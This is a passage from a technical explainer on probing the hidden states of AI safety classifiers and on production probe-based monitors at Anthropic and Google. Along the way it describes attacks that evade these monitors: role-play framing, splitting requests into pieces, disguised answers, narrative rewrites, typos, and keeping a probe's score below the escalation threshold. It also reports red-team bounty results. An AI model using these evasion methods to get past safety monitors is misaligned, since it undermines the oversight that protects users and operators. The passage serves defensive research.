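Attributions are of little use when a request's meaning comes from the whole passage. An analyst can instead train a probe that uses the classifier's hidden states to predict a property of the text, such as a harmful topic, a role-play framing or the language. Some services use similar probes for routing, but this one is used only to diagnose another classifier. If it predicts the property correctly on new texts, the hidden states carry information about that property.

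### Training a probe at each layer

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a classifier detects role-play. The analyst freezes the classifier, so that its weights stay fixed, and collects perhaps 250 requests with a role-play framing and 250 without one. Both groups should cover the same topics, or the probe could learn the topic and still appear to detect role-play. The classifier then processes every request, and the analyst saves the hidden state *h* from one layer, either for a single token or as an average over several. Training finds weights *w* and a constant *b* for which

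P(role-play | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 for the role-play requests and close to 0 for the others. The analyst measures accuracy on requests that the probe has not seen, and repeats the procedure at every layer.

Harmfulness usually becomes easier to decode in later layers. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), the accuracy of harmfulness probes on a language model ranged from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found that the hidden states of harmful prompts move steadily along a learned harm direction from layer to layer, while those of harmless prompts stay flat or fluctuate. They conclude that a prompt's surface form appears in early layers and its intent in later ones.

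Small encoders also carry some of this information. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, trained probes on eight small models, including a standard BERT with no safety training. With 500 training examples per subject, the BERT probes averaged an F1 score of 0.96 on finance requests, but only 0.72 on social-media messages and 0.69 on subtle hate speech.

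A low probe score is ambiguous. If a probe works well at layer 6 and badly at layer 12, the later layers may have discarded the information, or they may have changed it into a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

### Control tasks

A high score is also ambiguous, because a probe is itself a trained model and can learn a task from incidental cues. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. Their real task was to probe ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label belongs to which word.

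| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task the three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large MLP can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses a word's identity to predict its part of speech.

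*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its own probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which under that assumption would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test had shown the opposite. A hidden state that identifies a word contains what the probe needs to look up that word's random label, so the hidden state accounts for some of the success.

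Researchers now adapt the control to the cue they suspect a probe is relying on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work. Transplants from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. To test for this, one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat it, by an average AUC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. For a routing classifier, the suspect cue might be the dataset a request came from, since role-play prompts often come from a few public collections. An analyst could then shuffle the labels within each collection.

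### Testing whether a probe reads more than the words

Harmful and harmless requests usually differ in vocabulary, so a harmfulness probe may detect little more than alarming words. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. Researchers can measure how much a probe adds by comparing it with a classifier that uses only the text.

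Tsatsos (October 2026) made this comparison in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* for four base models, which are language models before any chat training. Tsatsos trained both classifiers on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, one safe prompt asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, and its unsafe counterpart asks about killing a person. Tsatsos always tested the classifiers on a type of prompt that was left out of the training data along with its counterparts, so that neither classifier could rely on words it had learned for that type.

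The text-only classifiers used word counts, word pairs, short character sequences or prompt length. Tsatsos then trained the probes and text classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on 655 toxic prompts from OR-Bench and 1,319 that only sound harmful.

| Base model | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
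| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, the probes clearly detected more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, their advantage over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so their false positives came mainly from prompts that sound dangerous. When such a probe flags a request, an analyst therefore cannot tell whether the model represents harm or only the appearance of harm.

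A threshold that flagged 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest also failed to transfer to OR-Bench, where it flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts.

Tsatsos also tested whether a probe still works after developers train a new model from the same base. Each base model had two successors, a chat model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (that is, trained on R1's written answers). Tsatsos defined the safety direction as the average hidden state of the unsafe prompts minus that of the safe ones. This direction rotated by 17° to 35° between base model and successor. But when Tsatsos applied the original probes unchanged to the successors, the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

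Some of this stability is simple geometry. Picture the safe and unsafe prompts as two round clouds of points of equal size, with their centres a distance *d* apart, measured in units of the clouds' spread. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

When the line between the centres turns by an angle θ away from the probe's direction, the distance between them along that direction falls from *d* to *d* × cos θ. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a *d* of 1.81. A rotation of 35° reduces this to 1.48, which still gives an AUC of 0.85.

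On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% this calculation predicts. This is probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it cannot change *w* · *h*. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for prompts that start with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so a large angle is not evidence that training damaged the representation of harm. An operator with a successor model has to test the old probe on it directly and set a new threshold.

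The study used only 450 training prompts, two families of base models and one distillation recipe. Its text-only classifiers were a weak baseline because counts of words and characters miss most of a sentence's meaning. Tsatsos did not test whether the models use the information that the probes detect.

### Information that a classifier holds but does not use

A probe can read information that has no influence on the output. Suppose a classifier's last hidden state consists of three numbers: *t* for a harmful topic, *r* for a role-play framing and *l* for the language. The final step computes

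score = 3t − 3r − 1

A probe could read the language perfectly from *l*, even though changing *l* would never change the score. The formula shows this directly here, but at a middle layer the analyst has to remove the information and run the rest of the network to see what changes.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's predictions of words. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the direction it used from every hidden state. For a probe with a single weight vector *w*, the new hidden state is

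h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

They then trained another probe on the result and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting that many directions could damage the predictions regardless of the property, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletions, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

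| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT's word predictions depend heavily on parts of speech but hardly at all on where phrases start, although a probe can decode both. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property affected BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but that evidence is weak because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states did almost as much damage as removing grammatical relations.

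An analyst could run the same test on a routing classifier by removing the role-play directions from the hidden states of missed requests. If the harm scores rise, and removing random directions does not raise them, the role-play framing was lowering the scores. If nothing changes, the classifier may still use the information in a non-linear form, which this method does not remove. The method can also remove properties that overlap with role-play, such as fiction in general.

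To test whether a direction plays a causal role in a classifier's decisions, the altered hidden state has to go back into the classifier, but Ermellino and colleagues put theirs back into the probe. They normalised the probe's weight vector *w* and subtracted α times the result from the hidden states of unsafe texts. The probe's label flipped to safe in nearly every case, whereas subtracting a random direction had almost no effect. They take this as strong evidence that the direction plays a causal role in the model's decisions. But the subtraction lowers the probe's score by exactly α times the length of *w*, so a large enough α must flip the label, whatever the model does with the information. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to *w*, so subtracting it barely affects the score.

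### Locating the failure behind a missed request

Probing can help distinguish two reasons why a classifier misses an adversarial prompt, such as a harmful request with a role-play framing. In the example above, *t* = 1 and *r* = 1 give a score of −1, so the classifier misses the request at a threshold of 0. It has represented the harmful topic, but the framing cancels it out in the final step. In another classifier, with a final step of 3*t* − 1, the framing might reduce *t* itself to 0.1. The score would then be −0.7, and the classifier would miss the request because it had hardly represented the harmful topic.

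A harmfulness probe would score the request high in the first classifier and low in the second. To fix the first, the operator only needs to replace the final step or add an output that reads the harm from an earlier layer. Retraining the final step of the second would achieve little because its hidden state contains almost no information about the harm, so the operator would have to retrain the inner layers on similar requests or switch to a more capable model.

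The best-known evidence for harm that a model represents but does not act on comes from chat models, where the decision is whether to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the models' hidden states. They report that some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) weaken the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal. Their post of the same title describes a test in which they asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

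Other jailbreaks seem to suppress the representation of harm. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found weaker harmfulness signals in most of the models it tested, but the jailbreaks that weakened the signal most were not the most successful. According to *HARC* (2026), jailbreaks can suppress either direction, and different classes of attack occupy separate regions of the plane that the two directions form.

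*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) challenges the idea that chat models reliably represent the harm they fail to act on. A harm score read from hidden states may reflect the model's assessment of the request or whether the model is about to refuse it. To separate the two, the paper examines requests that one model refused and another answered. If both models' scores depended only on the request, they could not each match their own model's decision. Across 15 models, scores read at the end of the request were largely independent of the decision, while those read just before the reply followed it closely.

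The scores that were independent of the refusal decision did not detect more harm than the refusals did. Mishra and colleagues tested them on reworded requests, setting every detector to the same false-positive rate as the model's refusals. The models refused 32.1% of the harmful requests. A linear probe at the end of the request detected 31.5%, and a text classifier trained on the same examples detected 32.7%. This classifier used vectors from a small general-purpose encoder, which made it a stricter comparison than Tsatsos's counts. The detector that Zhao and colleagues had proposed detected 23% at the end of the request and 44% just before the reply, where its score mostly reflects the refusal decision.

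Part of that gain was also an artefact, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The probes did have one clear advantage on requests wrapped in a persuasive justification, where their AUC was 0.11 higher than the text classifier's. The hidden states therefore held some information about harm that the text classifier had not extracted.

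*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) comes closest to separating the two failures inside guard models. Karne took 647 harmful requests and had each one written at three levels of directness, keeping the intent the same. Google's chat model Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect ones. The guard models also caught fewer of the indirect requests. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary requests, Qwen3Guard-8B flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones.

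Karne then computed a harm direction for each of two guards, using the difference between the guard's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows how many of the indirect requests exceeded the threshold on this direction and how many the guard itself flagged.

| Indirect requests | LlamaGuard-3-8B: harm direction | LlamaGuard-3-8B: verdict | Qwen3Guard-8B: harm direction | Qwen3Guard-8B: verdict |
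|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered by the chat model | 3% | 4% | 13% | 26% |
| Refused by the chat model | 23% | 26% | 40% | 55% |

The harm direction caught slightly less than the verdict in LlamaGuard and much less in Qwen3Guard. It should have caught more if the guards had represented the harm but not used it in their verdicts. This suggests that the guards barely represented the harm, although they may have stored it outside this single direction.

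Qwen3Guard also responds to bluntness itself. Karne calculated the average difference in hidden states between blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added it to the hidden states of the indirect requests that the chat model had answered, leaving their text unchanged. The guard then flagged 100% of them, up from 26%. The share still reached 96% when Karne calculated the difference from harmless requests only, while a random change of the same size had no effect. This supports the explanation that Qwen3Guard did poorly on Young's new prompts because it had learned the blunt style of public ones.

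Other research suggests that guard models do not use all the information in their hidden states. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) examines sequences of actions by AI agents that are unsafe even though no single message is harmful. Guard models' outputs miss this risk, but a probe can detect it in their hidden states, along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful content. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector using all the layers of a language model outperforms guard models that rely on the last one. This does not prove that guard models leave information in their earlier layers unused, because the detector's own training could also explain the better result.

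Retraining the whole guard was the right fix for the failure that Karne found. The results below are for Qwen3Guard at the same 1% threshold, on indirect requests that were not in the training data and that the chat model had answered.

| Training data | Harmful indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 23.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
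| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42.2% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 97.8% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 88.9% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

When only the harmful examples included indirect wording, the guard learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples at the same levels of indirectness removed most of those false positives, but the guard still flagged far more harmless requests with alarming words than before. The harm direction also changed. After the training in the last row, 95% of the indirect requests that the chat model had answered exceeded the direction's threshold, up from 13%, although most of the requests measured had also been in the training data.

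## Linear probes used as the classifier

A probe that detects harm in a model's hidden states can also serve as the classifier. To protect a live service, it has to score text while the model is still writing and flag very few of the harmless requests that make up nearly all traffic, whereas a diagnostic probe only has to work on a test set. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google each published a design meant to meet these requirements.

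### Why a probe costs almost nothing to run

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier because it reuses the served model's hidden states instead of processing the whole text again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates the difference using two of Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

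Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which learned from examples generated from a set of written rules, raised computing costs by 23.7%, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also checked requests and answers separately, and testers found two kinds of attack that exploited this. One splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces. The other gets the model to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless when checked without the request. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science benchmark from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

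Anthropic then tried an exchange classifier, which processes the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the original pair. To reduce this, Anthropic used a cascade, in which a small classifier screened traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it ran on every exchange. In Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe replaces the small classifier.

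### Training a probe to score an unfinished answer

The probe joins the hidden states from all layers at token *t* into one long vector ψₜ and computes

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

with learned weights W and a constant b. The training labels cover whole exchanges, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. A harmful exchange often starts harmlessly, and its label does not show where the harm begins.

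Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual training. The first is to average the scores of 16 consecutive tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 12, the average is about −1.1, so the single high score does not cause a flag at a threshold of 0. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer ones did worse. The deployed system uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into the previous average, so it stores only one number.

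The second change is to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. An ordinary loss counts every token equally. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful later. The model processes text from left to right, so the hidden states in the two openings are identical, but the labels differ. An ordinary loss therefore pushes the probe towards estimating a 50% chance of harm for the harmless opening.

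Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position by

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

where the sum runs over all positions *s*, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions that the probe scores as clearly harmless get almost no weight. For example, suppose the smoothed scores at four positions are −4, −4, −4 and 3:

| Exchange with these scores | Ordinary average loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
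|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after a harmless opening | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless throughout | 0.78 | 3.04 |

In the harmful exchange, the probe scored both the opening and the ending correctly, but the ordinary loss penalises it heavily for the opening, while the weighted loss hardly penalises it there. In the harmless exchange, the score of 3 is a false alarm, which the weighted loss penalises almost in full. That heavy penalty suits a system that stops an answer at the first flag, because one false alarm is enough to interrupt a legitimate user.

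The researchers trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They set each classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At that setting, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving out the smoothing, the weighted loss or some of the layers made the probe perform worse.

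However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Matching their flag rates on WildChat does not prevent this, probably because general conversation contains little advanced science. In a biology router, most of these wrongly flagged requests would come from scientists.

### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

Two classifiers can compensate for each other's mistakes if they fail on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues compared how several classifiers ranked the red-team exchanges. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than those from the two separate classifiers. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers.

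The researchers chose the weights for each pair of classifiers using the same attacks they used to measure the result, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it is. This is a minor problem, because equal weights did almost as well for the pairs that included the probe. A larger problem is that the attacks came from a fixed collection, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. If red-teamers had designed those attacks to get past text classifiers, that alone could make text classifiers fail on the same attacks and make a probe look complementary.

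In the final system, which protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the system computes

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, and at a threshold of 0 the answer continues. If the probe's score is 4 and the classifier's is still −3, the combined score is 0.85, and the system blocks the answer. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe score but not a very high one. An operator could also use the combined score to trigger a fallback instead of a block.

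Anthropic ran the system on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score flagged 0.05%, so about one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a flag. Most of the probe's false positives therefore use extra compute and do not affect the user. But the classifier runs only on escalated exchanges, so an attacker can avoid it by keeping the probe's score below the escalation threshold.

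### Red-teaming results

Red-teamers could earn up to $35,000 for a method that got detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as complete as an unprotected model's. The table compares the four systems and shows how much computation each uses relative to the first.

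| System | Relative cost | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

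Finding the attack on the final system took 30 of an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. No attack method produced answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

One vulnerability is too few for a firm comparison. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations assume that attempts are independent, and Anthropic also changed the questions, bounties and protected model between rounds. The results are consistent with the claim that the probe cut the cascade's compute by a factor of eight without an obvious loss of robustness, but they are weak evidence that it made the system more robust.

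The failure to find a universal attack also does not show that none exists. The bounty programme found none against the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% flag rate as an 87% drop from its original classifiers, which refused 0.38% of traffic. The drop is only about a third when measured against Anthropic's newer version of that design, shown in the first row of the table. Both intermediate systems flagged less traffic than the final one. The clearest gain is in the computing required, which Anthropic puts at about 1% extra on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

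### Google's probes for very long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) worked on a different problem, the length of the text. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to separate from legitimate security work and even from ordinary programming. A prompt can also be about a million tokens long, with only a few of them harmful.

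The simplest linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 100 harmful tokens that score 5 and the rest score −2, the average is about −2.0, almost the same as without the harmful part. Taking the highest token score instead would catch the harmful part, but a single false alarm anywhere in the prompt would then trigger a flag. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless prompt of the same length would be flagged about 59% of the time.

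Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Within each window, learned attention weights give some tokens more influence than others. The probe passes hidden states from one middle layer through a small network before scoring them, so it is no longer linear. They trained it only on short prompts because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive.

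They tested the probes on several kinds of distribution shift and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a classifier:

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
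| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The windows almost solved the length problem but helped little with multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful aim emerges over several messages. The linear probe with a moving average missed the fewest of these attacks, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Its results are a poor guide to Anthropic's probe, which uses every layer and a different loss. Kramár and colleagues also note that their training set-up suited larger probes. On public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with a linear method.

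The threshold matters as much as the probe's design. Kramár and colleagues first chose thresholds by weighting a false positive on ordinary traffic fifty times as heavily as a missed attack. The windowed probe then flagged only 0.2% of ordinary coding prompts but missed 70% of the rewritten attacks. Because the probes missed so many attacks, they lowered the weight to ten times, which gave the results in the table. With the new weight, the windowed probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 42% of the attacks.

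For the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each harmful request into a narrative, and another model checked that the answer was still harmful. Kramár and colleagues call this adaptive red-teaming, but the attacker got only one attempt and no feedback. They had first tried up to ten rounds with feedback, and found that independent first attempts succeeded more often. A persistent human attacker might still do better than either method. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

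Like Anthropic, Google combined its probe with a language model. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. At about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, this cascade already made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone. The error was lowest when Flash classified about 8% of cases, although the share given in an appendix is nearer 3%, and the error bars are wide. Unlike in Anthropic's system, the second model doesn't check cases where the probe's score is very high, so it can't correct false positives among them. Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

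### How ordinary typos disturb a probe

Small mistakes in a prompt can also affect a probe, depending on which tokens it uses. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) traced how a typo changes the hidden states of three language models. It cites a finding that more than 40% of real user inputs contain typos or grammatical errors.

A typo hardly changes the length of a hidden state but turns it in a new direction. If the length is R and the angle is θ, the state moves by a distance of

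2R sin(θ/2)

and a linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of its weight vector. A turn of 10° moves the state by 0.17R, and a turn of 50° by 0.85R. At the mistyped token itself, one wrong letter turned the state by 43° to 56° on average. For comparison, the states at the end of two unrelated prompts were 34.6° apart on average in Llama-3.1-8B.

The disturbance from a typo was below 15% of its original size about ten tokens later, because later hidden states also draw on the correctly typed text. A typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the final hidden state by only about 5°.

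Many published probes use only the final token of the request, so a typo just before it can change the score considerably. David and colleagues trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. They then added common typos, changing an average of 3.3 characters per message. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without the typos and 85.4% with them. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting only the AUC would have hidden most of this drop. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because some malicious prompts with typos score below harmless ones.

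Typos affected the language models themselves much less. Another model compared 594 pairs of answers to clean and mistyped prompts, including some with far more typos, and rated 94.6% of the pairs as responding to the same intent.

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network at the same token did not help, and the network lost 12.5 points. Probes that combined all the tokens lost at most 0.5 points. But when typos affected about half the words, the probe that averaged all tokens lost 16.8 points, while the final-token probe lost 6.9. Probes that used attention or the highest score lost about 4 points because they can give corrupted tokens less weight.

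David and colleagues also tried two ways of repairing the final-token probe. The first was to train it on text with random typos. The second was to add about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message and apply the probe to the hidden state at the end of that text, where the effect of the typos has largely faded. The added text is discarded before the model answers.

| Final-token probe | Malicious prompts caught, clean text | Malicious prompts caught, with typos |
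|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on typos | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| With added text after the message | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The added text works better because it does not depend on guessing which typos people will make. It delayed a single request by less than 4 milliseconds and a batch of 32 requests by 71 to 135 milliseconds.

The researchers tested the probes on only one model and one layer, and chose the typos in advance. An attacker who tried many variants against the probe could cause more errors. Unfamiliar data is a bigger problem than typos, since accuracy was only about 80% on datasets left out of training, even without typos. Anthropic's 16-token smoothing probably protects its probe from isolated typos, because a probe that averaged the last 16 tokens lost only 0.9 points in this study, but neither paper tests this directly.

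### What is still interpretable

An analyst could plot the score from Anthropic's probe through an answer to find where it rose, then calculate exactly how much each layer contributed at that point. Guard models don't allow such an exact breakdown. Google's probes lose part of this advantage because a small network transforms the hidden states before scoring, but a design that takes the highest score still identifies the token or window responsible.

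The breakdown is easy to over-interpret. The hidden state at a flagged token also carries information from earlier text, so that text may have caused the flag. Neighbouring layers hold much of the same information, so training could shift weight between them with little effect on the scores. A large contribution from layer 20 is therefore weak evidence that the model detects harm there.

The individual numbers are even harder to interpret. Suppose a hidden state is (3, 4) and the weights are (1, 0). The first number contributes 3 to the score and the second contributes 0. If both vectors are rotated by the same angle, the state might become (−1.4, 4.8) and the weights (0.6, 0.8). The score is still 3, but the first number now contributes −0.84 and the second 3.84. The contributions depend on the choice of coordinates, and the probe does not define what any coordinate means.

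An analyst has to run experiments to find out what the whole direction responds to. *False Sense of Security* replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content and kept the sentence structure. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers also reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of malicious test prompts. Classifiers based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

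Those probes used only the last token and the last layer and were trained on small public datasets, so the result may not apply to Anthropic's. But no one could rule out the same fault by inspecting Anthropic's weights. The extra flags on harmless science may occur because the probe reacts to technical vocabulary or to subjects close to the forbidden ones. Cunningham and colleagues do not identify the cause or the signals that the probe detects and the text classifier misses.

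A probe can also respond to how violations generally look rather than to the rule that defines them. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested this with cases that pair a scenario with a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. When they deleted the rule or swapped it for another, the accuracy of every probe and guard model they tested stayed the same. One guard model correctly located the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when they replaced that clause with a permissive one. Only models that reasoned step by step used the rule.

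Their own probe took the difference between the average hidden states of compliant and violating texts. On data from sources not used in training, its average AUC was 0.728, the same as a word-count classifier's. On regulatory cases, however, the probe scored 0.783 and the word-count classifier 0.523, so the probe did detect something beyond vocabulary there. The practical problem is that an operator who changes the policy has to relabel the data and retrain the probe.

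Updating the served model can also shift the scores, even if the probe doesn't change. When Tsatsos moved probes to distilled successors of the original models, the probes kept their AUC. But at the same threshold, they flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, compared with 29% to 42% on the original models.

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible for attackers who can see neither the hidden states nor the probe's score. But the red-teaming tested the whole system, so it does not show how robust the probe is by itself, and the typo study shows that hidden states can change a great deal while the model's understanding stays the same. Sadhu and colleagues used their probe to choose the best of several answers, which raised the share that followed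 instructions by 5.2 percentage points. When they tested an adaptive attacker with access to the model's weights, the attack removed the whole gain.

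## Sparse features and the shortcuts they expose

A probe's weights are hard to interpret because a single number in a hidden state has no fixed meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the hidden state as a list of features, many of which analysts can label, for example as "role-play" or "dangerous chemicals". An analyst can then train a classifier on the features and see which ones raise its score. Researchers who did this found that some of the most heavily weighted features depended on which datasets were in the training data.

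### From mixed numbers to labelled features

A neuron, or one number in a hidden state, usually responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in. Suppose a hidden state of two numbers has to represent three concepts:

chemistry = (1, 0), role-play = (−0.5, 0.87), code = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is −0.5 for both role-play and code, so an analyst who looks only at that number cannot tell them apart. An SAE has an encoder with one row of weights for each feature, and computes

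z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

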